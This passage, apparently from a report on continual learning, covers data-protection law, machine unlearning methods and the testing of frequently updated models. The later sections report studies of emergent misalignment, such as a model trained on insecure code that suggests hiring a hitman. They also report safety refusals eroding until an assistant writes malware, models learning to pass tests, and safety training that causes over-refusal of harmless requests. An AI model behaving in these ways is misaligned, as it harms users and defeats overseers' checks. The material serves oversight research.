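|---|---|---|
| Withdraw consent | At any time, if training relies on consent | Stop. Earlier training stays lawful. |
| Object | For reasons to do with her own situation, if training relies on legitimate interest | Stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers |
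| Ask for restriction | While the provider is assessing her objection | Store her data, but in general not train on it |
| Ask for erasure | After withdrawing consent, if no other legal basis applies, or after a successful objection, among other grounds | Delete her data without undue delay, with exceptions such as legal claims |

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. After erasing a user's data, the provider must also inform anyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

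The provider has a month to tell Marta what it has done, and can extend this by two months in complex cases. A company that retrains every five hours could release about 144 versions in that first month. Restriction therefore matters for systems that learn continually, because it keeps her data out of those updates while the provider considers her objection.

Whether a request for erasure applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejects the idea that trained models are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people it was trained on, either directly or through queries. Regulators have to judge this case by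 case. A model that can recite Marta's address would not be anonymous, but one that ranks lentils slightly higher because of her probably would be. The law may therefore allow a provider to keep using a model that her data influenced.

If a company had no legal basis for the training, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. But withdrawing permission doesn't make earlier training unlawful, so Marta's withdrawal alone wouldn't normally lead to such an order.

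In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also made companies delete models built on wrongly obtained data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), a settlement gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" such data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had complied. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted by World Privacy Forum, wrote that the commission had previously let offenders keep their algorithms. Mintz counts three later settlements with such a requirement, most recently with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. CyberScoop describes another, in which Amazon's camera company Ring had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

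The words "in part" could have drastic consequences for a system that learns continually. Each new version starts from the previous version's weights, so one week of wrongly collected data would contribute to every version released afterwards.

### What an opt-out can promise

"We won't train on your data" can mean several things, and the differences are larger when a model is never rebuilt from scratch.

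| Promise | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No training on new data | Next week's basket stays out of training. | The provider can still train on stored baskets. |
| No further training on stored data | None of her data enters later updates. | Later versions inherit weights that her data helped to shape. |
| No influence on future models | The provider builds later models from weights she never affected. | The current model stays in use until then. |
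| No influence on current models | The provider retrains the model, applies unlearning or withdraws it. | Copies that other people have downloaded remain. |

If a developer trains each major version from scratch, keeping the second promise eventually fulfills the third. If each version instead continues from the last, fulfilling the third promise requires a separate step. A provider should therefore say which promise it is making and when that promise will take full effect.

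The EDPB suggests measures that go beyond the legal minimum, such as letting people opt out before training starts without giving a reason, erasing data even when the legal grounds for erasure don't apply, or leaving time between collecting data and using it. These measures can count in a company's favour when regulators assess whether it may rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB also notes that when a model adapts to what people tell it, it may matter whether they expected this to change only their own service or everyone's. Marta might be happy for the assistant to remember her diet but not want her data in the shared model, so the provider should offer her a separate control for each.

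### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the model that a training method $\mathcal{A}$ produces from the data $D$, and let $S$ be the data to remove. A removal procedure $\mathcal{U}$ achieves exact unlearning if

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),D,S)\;\overset{d}{=}\;\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$$

where the sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data can produce different weights, so the unlearned model doesn't have to match any particular retrained one.

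Certified approximate unlearning allows a small, proven difference. If $M$ is the unlearned model and $M'$ is the reference model it should resemble, then for every set $W$ of possible models

$$\Pr[M\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M'\in W]+\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr[M'\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M\in W]+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, anything that happens 10% of the time with the reference model happens between 6.1% and 16.5% of the time with the unlearned one. Someone who inspects the model can therefore learn little about whether it was ever trained on Marta's data.

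These methods usually move the weights close to the values retraining would have produced, then add random noise to hide the remaining difference. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

These definitions differ from the EDPB's test for anonymity because they concern any influence on the weights, even if nobody could use it to discover anything about Marta. A provider that promises to remove her influence is promising more than one that says its model contains no personal data.

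### Retraining one shard at a time

Retraining from scratch achieves exact unlearning, but it would be absurdly expensive to do for every departing customer. Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, describe SISA, published by Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021, as the state of the art in exact unlearning. The name stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", and the method works as follows:

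1. Divide the training data into, say, ten shards, with all of a customer's data in the same shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a checkpoint before each slice.
4. To make a prediction, combine the outputs of all ten models, for example by a vote.
5. When Marta asks for deletion, find her shard, restore the checkpoint from before her data first appeared, and retrain that one model without her.

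With the data split into ten equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on only a tenth of the data, even without slices. Suppose each shard also has ten slices, training goes through them once in order, and Marta's data is in a random slice. The provider then has to repeat an average of 5.5 of the ten slices, or 5.5% of the original training.

Sharding saves less retraining when many people ask for deletion at once. If ten customers in random shards ask in the same week, they affect about 6.5 of the ten shards on average. Fifty customers affect nearly all of them, so the provider has to retrain almost everything. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which is a serious disadvantage for a large language model.

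The method also requires the learner's earlier data, which continual learners often don't keep. Özdenizci and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work without this data because there is nothing to retrain on. To be able to remove Marta's influence next year, the provider has to keep everyone else's data until then, which isn't good for their privacy.

### When people leave because of what the system did

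Many unlearning guarantees assume that deletion requests don't depend on the models the provider has already released. Gupta and colleagues examined what happens without this assumption in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). SISA is a clear example of the problem.

Suppose the provider assigns customers at random to two shards, and the released model's behaviour reveals who shares a shard with Marta. Those people all ask for deletion, leaving Marta in her shard and three customers in the other. When the provider retrains her shard without the deleted data, she is certain to be alone in it. If it had instead trained from scratch on the four remaining customers, with a new random split, she would have had a one in eight chance of being alone. The two procedures produce different distributions, so this isn't exact unlearning, even though the provider followed every step of the method.

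In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) say that the usual definition for a sequence of deletions isn't well posed when requests depend on earlier releases, so they assume that requests are independent of those releases.

The assumption that deletion requests don't depend on a model's outputs is doubtful for an assistant that learns from its users. People may well delete their data because the assistant suggested something embarrassing or revealed what it had learned about them. A provider can hide some of the information that makes such requests a problem, but it can't stop users from reacting to the assistant.

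### Other people's data changes too

Continual learning makes it harder even to define what the model should look like after a deletion. Suppose Marta is among the first customers to buy a new lentil soup. The shared model learns from her purchase and offers the soup more widely, thousands of people buy it, and their purchases train the next update. Deleting Marta's data leaves all the records of those later purchases, some of which wouldn't exist if the model hadn't learned from hers.

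Removing a user's influence from a model could be judged by either of two standards. One is the model the provider would get by training only on everyone else's data as recorded, which it can produce by retraining. The other is the model that would exist if the user had never used the service. Nobody can produce that model, because nobody knows what other customers would have bought if the assistant hadn't learned from that user and had offered them something else.

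Some researchers ask for something like the second standard. Benarroch and colleagues cite a 2020 definition by Garg and colleagues, which requires the data collector to end up in the same state as if the person had never contacted them.

The first standard seems good enough for an ordinary customer. The other customers did choose the soup, their purchase records are their own data, and one household's effect on them is usually tiny. The standard is worse for removing a poisoning campaign. If the ready-meal seller's 400 accounts got its meals recommended to everyone, deleting those accounts leaves the orders that other customers placed because of the recommendations. The provider may then also need to discount honest purchases from that period.

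### Unlearning between updates

*Online Learning and Unlearning* (Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal, 2025) studies deletion while learning continues. The learner updates its weights by gradient descent each round, and people can ask it to remove the data from any earlier round. After a deletion, all its future outputs must be nearly indistinguishable from those of a learner that skipped that round. The order and content of the data are fixed in advance, so the guarantee uses the first standard and doesn't cover the soup's effect on other customers.

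Their passive method relies on the fact that later training can wear away the effect of earlier data:

1. In round $u$, training on Marta's data moves the weights by at most $\Delta_u$.
2. Compare these weights with those of a learner that skipped her. Each later update brings the two closer, multiplying the gap by at most $\gamma$.
3. When she asks for deletion in round $\tau$, the gap is therefore at most $\gamma^{\tau-u}\Delta_u$.
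4. The learner adds random noise in proportion to that limit to every weight and carries on.

With $\gamma=0.9$, 35% of the original gap could remain after 10 rounds, but only 0.5% after 50. The method takes almost no extra computation and needs no old data. However, $\gamma$ is below 1 only when the losses are strongly convex (curved everywhere). If they are merely convex, the gap may not shrink at all.

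The active method uses more computation so that it can add less noise. When a deletion request arrives, it takes several gradient steps on all the data seen so far, then more steps on everything except the deleted data, and finally adds noise. The provider therefore has to store the remaining data.

Hu and colleagues use regret to measure how much deletion worsens performance. They compare the learner with the best fixed choice for all the data, recalculated after each deletion to exclude the deleted rounds. The table shows how the regret bounds grow with the number of rounds $T$ and deletions $k$, ignoring constants.

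| Method | Regret, strongly convex | Regret, convex | Steps per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the data | $\log T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\tau$ |
| Discard everything and restart | $k\log T$ | $k\sqrt T$ | 1 |
| Passive | $\log T+k^2+G$ | $\sqrt T+k^2+G$ | 1 |
| Active | $\log T+k^2+G$ | None given | About $\log(k\tau)$ |

The term $G$ represents the effect of the deletions' timing and differs in each case. For the passive method, it also grows with the number of weights, because the method adds noise to every weight. In the convex case, each deletion contributes to $G$ through the ratio $\tau/u^2$, so removing earlier data adds more. If a customer leaves in round 1,000, removing data from round 10 adds about 50 times as much as removing data from round 500, taking each deletion by itself.

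Hu and colleagues say that their methods beat restarting by a factor of $k$, the number of deletions. This holds for the part of the bound that grows with $T$, but not for the whole bound when there are many deletions. With 1,000 rounds, $\log T$ is about 7, so the $k^2$ term in their bound exceeds restarting's $k\log T$ after eight deletions. In the convex case, restarting has the worse bound until $k$ reaches about 30. These are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that restarting would work better, but they also don't show that the new methods suit a service with thousands of deletions.

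The active method's step count also understates its running time, because a single step over all the stored data takes longer as the data grow. Low regret doesn't mean that the learner keeps up with changing tastes, since the comparison strategy changes only when someone deletes data. Marta's assistant would need a method that handles both deletions and changing tastes, and the bounds for drifting preferences don't include deletions.

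### Errors that build up over many deletions

Each approximate deletion usually starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can accumulate. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) calculated how many steps of Newton's method are enough for each deletion to keep these errors under control. Newton's method takes the curvature of the loss into account, so it needs far fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent. The table lists their results.

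| What the provider keeps between deletions | Guarantee for each release separately | Guarantee for the whole series of releases |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished model without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published, noisy model | 2 | 3 |

A guarantee for the whole series of releases protects against someone who saves and compares every version, but it requires more noise. For the same remaining error, the noise grows with the square root of the number of releases, so a series of 100 needs ten times as much as a single release. Keeping an unpublished model saves work, but Benarroch and colleagues cite research showing that such a model can leak deleted records into later updates.

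These results hold even when people eventually delete a fixed fraction of all the data, which makes them much stronger than a guarantee that covers only a few requests. But they apply to generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, in which a prediction depends on a weighted sum of the inputs.

Benarroch and colleagues reduce the training and noise needed to delete a user's data by changing the reference model. Most earlier methods compare the current model with one retrained without any of the deleted data. That standard gets harder to meet with every request, because the noise has to hide the influence of everyone who has left. For Marta's request, the new method uses a reference model trained as if she had never taken part, while everyone else joined and left just as they did. The method then has to hide only her effect, so a fixed number of corrective training steps and a bounded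 amount of noise are enough, however many people left before her.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits from 2,480 people, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 100 deletion requests, each removing all of one writer's images. The model, a logistic regression on features from a frozen image network, was 88.4% accurate before any deletion. Differential privacy, the main alternative, adds enough noise during the original training to limit the effect of any one person's data, so it makes no change to the model when someone leaves.

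| Method | Training steps per request | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 200 | 88.3% (after the last request) |
| New method, more steps | 51 | 87.4% |
| New method, fewer steps | 5 | 81.0% |
| Differential privacy, at most 34 images per writer | 0 | 79.6% |
| Differential privacy, all images | 0 | 76.6% |

In a separate test with single images, the new method needed 5 steps per request to reach an accuracy that took an older method about 340. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the older method's certificate covers everyone who has left as a group. The new method gives each person a separate certificate, and these don't combine into a guarantee for the group.

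The separate certificates also require that people leave independently. Benarroch and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using an artificial user with 16 copies of a mislabelled image. They scored how well an attacker could tell whether the user's data had ever been in the model; the certificate allowed a score of at most 0.30. The attacker scored 0.15 when the data was deleted in one request, but 0.91 when it was deleted in eight requests, each certified as if it were independent. This was a worst case, since an ordinary writer's data stayed close to undetectable either way.

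If Marta and Jonas leave together, the provider should therefore treat their requests as one. This is manageable for a couple, but after a data breach thousands of people may leave for the same reason, and the provider would have to hide all of them at once.

The guarantee also requires the provider to withdraw the old model when it releases the new one, since anyone with both could compare them to reconstruct the deleted data. A provider can do this if it serves the model from its own computers, but not if it has published the weights.

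### Deleted data that comes back

Neural networks don't meet the mathematical conditions for these guarantees, so researchers mostly test unlearning methods for them by experiment. Most tests have used a single deletion, but two studies from 2026 found that repeated deletions can cause problems that don't appear after just one.

In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) removed nine of an image classifier's 100 classes, three at a time. The table shows results for six methods and full retraining.

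| Method | Accuracy on the first three deleted classes, right after deletion | The same, after the second deletion | Accuracy on remaining classes, first to third deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 76.6 → 77.2% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 77.2 → 78.0% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 72.0 → 71.6% |
| Boundary shrinking | 12.9% | 45.3% | 63.2 → 51.7% |
| NegGrad | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.3 → 64.7% |
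| SSD | 6.1% | 6.2% | 68.5 → 37.9% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 75.7 → 77.3% |

NegGrad trains the model to get the deleted images wrong, but most of the deleted knowledge returned after the next deletion, even though the model never saw those images again. SSD kept the deleted classes mostly forgotten but ruined the rest of the model. Park and colleagues' method, SAFER, avoided both problems. SCRUB also did fairly well on the first deleted classes, but the model still recognised 7.6% of images from the third set right after deletion.

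*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on much longer series of deletions. When each request removed a random 1% of the training images, deletion became less effective as requests accumulated. By the last request, the model's accuracy on the images it was supposed to forget was about 33.2% higher than when the same method made only one deletion. When each request removed a whole class, two methods kept working on new requests, but the model began to recognise classes they had removed earlier.

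The researchers attribute this to different deletions pushing the weights in similar directions. If each deletion amplifies earlier changes in a shared direction by at least 5%, for example, sixty deletions amplify them more than eighteenfold. To keep the model stable, training must either make smaller changes, which leaves new deletions incomplete, or counteract the earlier changes, which partly undoes old deletions. The proof covers only linear models and a simplified description of neural networks, but the researchers also saw updates shrink in real neural networks.

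A model retrained without a random 1% of its images would still classify many of those images correctly, because it would have learned from similar ones. Low accuracy on deleted images therefore doesn't show that their influence is gone, and driving it too low could reveal which images the provider removed. But the return of deleted classes is clearly a failure, since a model retrained without a class scores zero on it.

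Both studies deleted data from a finished model without training it on anything new. In a live system, ordinary updates happen between deletions, and those updates might weaken the remaining traces of the deleted data or help restore them. The provider would also find this hard to check, because testing whether the model still recognises Marta's data requires a copy of that data, which the provider should have erased.

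### How far this reaches large language models

None of the guarantees above covers the weights of a large language model. The proofs by Hu, Shang, Benarroch and their colleagues all require a convex or strongly convex loss, and a language model's loss is neither. SISA's argument doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, but dividing the data among ten language models would be expensive and make each one worse.

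Developers can still fine-tune a language model to stop it from repeating particular information. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, conclude from earlier research that such training often suppresses a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it, so a little further training can bring the behaviour back. A provider that updates its model every week does plenty of further training. Pan and Wang also cite evidence that repeated rounds of such fine-tuning can undo earlier deletions and weaken the model's general abilities, much as in the image classifiers.

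Their own system does not change the model's weights. It groups the material to be forgotten by topic, has a language model write a short refusal rule for each topic, and then discards the material. The system then checks whether each incoming question is close to one of these topics. If so, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse.

With these rules, Qwen3-14B refused 94% to 96% of questions testing hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and 3.3% of ordinary test questions. Each deletion only adds rules, so a new deletion can't damage an earlier one, and the provider can reverse a deletion by removing its rules.

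This is useful for blocking information, but it isn't unlearning under either definition. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the rules. A retrained model wouldn't know the answers to questions about Marta, whereas a refusal suggests that there is something to hide. If the rule names her, the provider is still storing data about her.

Refusals help even less with the influence of feedback. Marta's purchases may have only made the shared model recommend lentils a little more often, without giving it anything to recite, so no question would trigger a refusal rule. The dependable way to remove her influence from a shared language model is still to retrain it from weights that her data didn't affect.

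### Designing for removal

Because removing data from weights is difficult, a provider should decide before training how it will respond when users withdraw permission. The table compares several designs.

| Design | What happens when Marta withdraws | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletable memory | The provider deletes her notes. | Summaries and other notes may repeat them. |
| Adapter for each user | The provider deletes her adapter. | Other users don't benefit from what it learned. |
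| Delay before training | Recent data never reaches the weights. | Updates use older data, and earlier data isn't affected. |
| Dated checkpoints | The provider restores weights from before her data and repeats later updates without her. | Removing a long-standing customer takes almost complete retraining. |
| Scheduled rebuild | Her influence ends at the next rebuild. | She has to wait, and the provider has to keep other users' data. |

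A provider can remove exactly what a system has stored in a user's memory and adapters if it keeps them separate from everything shared. But that separation is easy to lose. For example, if an agent has copied a user's preferences into a summary, deleting the original note leaves the copy. Similarly, decisions based on a permission can remain in effect after the user revokes it.

Özdenizci and colleagues try to combine the benefits of separate and shared weights in one network. The system trains a small subset of the weights for each new task and then freezes it. Later tasks can also use weights from earlier ones. To forget a task, the system resets that task's weights, then uses a small store of saved examples to retrain any that later tasks also used.

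The remaining weights of those later tasks were trained to work alongside the borrowed ones, so they may still retain information about the deleted task. It is hard to see how resetting only the borrowed weights makes the removal exact. The method also deletes whole tasks, such as one set of image classes. If each household counted as a task, a network of fixed size would soon run out of unused weights.

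Delaying training works well for users who change their minds quickly. If the provider waits 30 days before training on each piece of data, a customer who objects within 30 days of signing up never influences the shared model. A delay wouldn't suit Cursor, which relies on fresh data, but a supermarket assistant can learn much more slowly.

Dated checkpoints are most useful for removing the data of recent customers. Suppose the provider has made 24 monthly updates, each using the same amount of compute, and saved the weights before each one. Removing the data of a customer who joined two months ago means repeating two updates, while removing the data of one who joined at the start means repeating all 24. If the provider handles requests in monthly batches, the longest-standing customer in each batch determines how many updates it must repeat, and a large batch will nearly always include someone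 who joined in the early months.

For a large shared model, the most practical answer is probably to rebuild it on a schedule. Once a year, for example, the provider could take a base model that contains no customer data and train it on the data it still has permission to use. Between rebuilds, it would leave Marta's data out of every update. Her earlier data would still influence the model until the next rebuild, but the provider could give her a date by which that influence would be gone.

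That date is accurate only if the rebuild doesn't reintroduce her influence. Developers often train new models on answers from old ones, which is one way that ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins may have spread. If the old shared model writes training examples for the new one, it could pass on some of what it learned from Marta. The provider therefore has to record which data and earlier models were used to make each training set, including the sets that a model wrote.

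## Testing, limiting and reversing updates

A provider that rebuilds its shared model once a year still releases many updates in between, and must decide whether each one is fit to replace the last. Test results for a continually learning model soon go out of date because the tested version is replaced, whereas results for a frozen model stay informative until the next version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay describes an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when tested. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving in after an objection usually works. Over thousands of conversations, it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it.

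Per-user learning makes testing harder. If a million households each have their own notes, the provider is running a million slightly different systems and can't test every one after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that developers tune their monitoring software on the released version too. As the model's reasoning changes, a monitor that reads it may raise false alarms or miss new kinds of failure.

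### How ordinary training weakens safety

Training can make a model less safe even when the data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two seven-billion-parameter models complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary datasets such as school maths and code.

Several rounds of training can make a model less safe, even when every task is harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two open models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They then sent each model 240 harmful requests. Averaged over all six task orders, the share of requests the models complied with rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. Every order left both models less safe than at the start.

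The effect of an update also depended on the updates before it. Updating Llama on science questions raised its compliance by 4.6 percentage points when that update came first, but by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last. A provider that tests each kind of update on a fresh copy of its model could therefore approve one that does much more damage when it follows several others.

A fault that a model learns on a narrow task can also affect its behaviour on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting that a user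 who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. This suggests that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from the code. Models trained on the insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a test that counts refusals could miss the problem.

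The exact rates are less certain than the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the scoring threshold substantially shifts the rates for the same answers.

It is unclear how far these results apply to small, frequent updates. In the experiments, models learned to imitate thousands of answers from other sources, whereas a system like Cursor's learns from its own recent outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, in maths, science and tool use. When both methods taught the new task equally well, reinforcement learning erased much less of the model's earlier abilities. This is probably because it makes some of the model's existing answers more common, while imitation can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have given.

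In Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, how far training had moved a model, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the new task, accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52. Shenfeld and colleagues tested for forgetting of general skills and knowledge, but not of refusals. Reinforcement learning can also spread a habit beyond the setting where a developer rewards it, as OpenAI found with its models' mentions of goblins. A single five-hour update is probably much safer than the training in these experiments, but none of the experiments tracked a model's safety through hundreds of such updates.

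### 144 releases in a month

A provider that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor does, makes 144 releases in 30 days. Suppose the provider blocks any version that scores more than 0.1 percentage points below its predecessor. Every release could pass this test while the total loss reached $144\times0.1=14.4$ points. If the model refused 90% of harmful requests before these releases, it might refuse only 75.6% after them.

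Losses this small are almost impossible to detect one at a time. With 1,000 test questions and scores near 90%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, assuming their errors are independent. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 720,000 questions. A release rule that requires "no significant regression" will therefore let these losses through.

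Comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as the last version to pass a full evaluation, makes the same 1,000 questions far more useful for detecting gradual losses. If each release loses 0.1 points, the total loss reaches twice the standard error after 27 releases, which takes less than six days.

If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. Drug regulators call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the same process for medical software that keeps learning. Accuracy regularly declined under approval rules that set no limit on the rate of wrong approvals. Two rules that limited this rate slowed the decline without blocking many useful updates.

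A provider therefore needs one limit on change from the previous version, to catch sudden faults, and another on change from the fixed reference, to catch slow decline. But some behaviour should move away from the reference. Marta's assistant should offer her less chicken than it did two years ago, while remaining just as honest about prices and careful with her card. Tests with a fixed standard should cover only behaviour that should stay the same, such as this honesty and care.

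Even a good test suite misses problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no test for how often its model mentioned goblins, and learned of the habit from complaints about the model's tone and from a researcher who had noticed the word. A suite also becomes less reliable with reuse. After 144 rounds, the developer will have kept many changes partly because they happened to do well on those particular questions, so it should hold some questions back and use them rarely. If test conversations end up in the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

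### Limits on distance from a reference model

The Oxford Martin essay proposes "drift bounds", which would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. The usual measure is KL divergence. For a request $x$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

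where $\pi$ is the current model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it becomes large when the current model often gives answers that the reference almost never would. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually estimate it token by token, as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the text the current model actually wrote.

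Developers can also penalise this distance during training, as they commonly do in RLHF. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested such a penalty on Qwen2.5-7B with four kinds of subtly harmful training data, and compared it with mixing in 5% carefully chosen safe examples. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

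| Harmful training data | No defence | KL penalty | 5% safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The penalty resists every large change, including useful ones. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on an artificial algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings. It got 30% to 38% of the problems right after ordinary training, but at most 1% after training with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model initially had little ability in. The difference may be that the algebra contradicted what the model had learned, while Faroese mostly added to it.

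A penalty can also miss a dangerous change that affects few requests. Suppose one training request in 10,000 is harmful, and the model goes from refusing 99% of these requests to refusing 10%. If we count only whether the model refuses or complies, the divergence on harmful requests is about 3.8, but this adds only about 0.0004 to the average over all requests. A provider should therefore also measure divergence on a fixed set of requests that includes many harmful ones.

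Another weakness is that developers have good reasons to move the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training the penalty can come to dominate, so the model almost stops improving. It addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent version of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that these resets worked better than weakening the penalty, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) offers a proof, for a simplified setting, of why they help.

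After a reset, however, the penalty limits only the distance from the new reference. For a simple model whose output is a number that follows a bell curve of fixed width, the divergence grows with the square of the distance the curve has moved. If each of 144 releases has a divergence of 0.001 from the one before, and all move in the same direction, the last has a divergence of $144^2\times0.001\approx20.7$ from the starting model. If they move in random directions, the divergence averages about 0.14. Small steps are therefore weak evidence that the model is still close to where it started. A provider can train with a moving reference, but it should keep measuring the distance from a fixed one.

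Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested how informative that measurement is. They trained three models of about one billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to classify central bank statements, answer science questions and do arithmetic, using 500 examples for each task. After each task, they measured how far the model had diverged from the original on a fixed set of questions they never used for training. The starting accuracies in the table are derived from the gains they report.

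| Model | Divergence after all three tasks | Average accuracy on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 3.3 | 38.0 → 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8 | 42.5 → 48.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8.0 | 40.4 → 32.0% |

The model that diverged most was the only one that ended up worse than it began. But Gemma's divergence rose only from 3.0 to 3.7 during the science training, while its accuracy on the earlier banking task fell by 24 points. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was −0.68 across both task orders, but a weak −0.29 in the reversed order alone. Paula and colleagues conclude that the measure isn't ready to be used as a threshold for intervening. A sudden rise in divergence is a good reason to run more tests, but tests are still needed when divergence is low.

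### Repeating the alignment training

If updates wear away a model's safety training, the provider can keep renewing it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving the model a small amount of training in its intended character before each release, for example once a day.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a version of this by adding 500 safety examples to every 5,000 task examples. One method trained the model to imitate safe answers, and the other trained it to match the original model's probabilities on the same examples. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so a model can easily refuse them by mistake.

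| Training | Mistral, harmful requests answered | Mistral, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful requests answered | Llama, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks, imitating safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks, matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
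| Tasks, both methods | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Imitating safe answers made Mistral very safe but much less useful. Matching the original model prevented most of the decline, but it also preserved the original's faults, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a provider that tested its model only on those tasks would not notice that it had begun refusing harmless requests.

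The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers to which an aligned model gave a much higher probability than misaligned models did, and removed refusals because these made the model less coherent. The selected examples reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average and didn't stop the model from learning the new algebra. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, safety examples did little to protect vulnerable users. General examples of good behaviour may not correct a fault that appears only with certain users.

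The Oxford Martin essay expresses the hope that developers will eventually check the internal mechanisms behind refusal instead of sampling behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that such checks could mislead. They tracked a pattern of activity inside each model that earlier research had linked to refusing. In Mistral, the training that made the model safest changed this pattern a lot (cosine similarity to the original of 0.72, where 1 means no change). Training the model to match the original left the pattern almost intact (0.98), but the resulting model answered far more harmful requests.

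### Judges, early users and held-back users

A frozen judge is a model with fixed weights that scores every new version. This keeps the standard from drifting along with the model, as it did when Kongsilp's models graded themselves. The judge can detect a decline in anything it recognises, but not failures that don't appear in its input, such as a booking that never went through. Its standard also becomes outdated as products and users' language change. A provider that replaces the judge should have both the old and new judges score the same old answers. Otherwise, it may mistake a change of judge for a change in the model.

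The judge that approves releases should also differ from any judge that supplies rewards. Otherwise, the release test will measure what the training rewarded, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o partly did.

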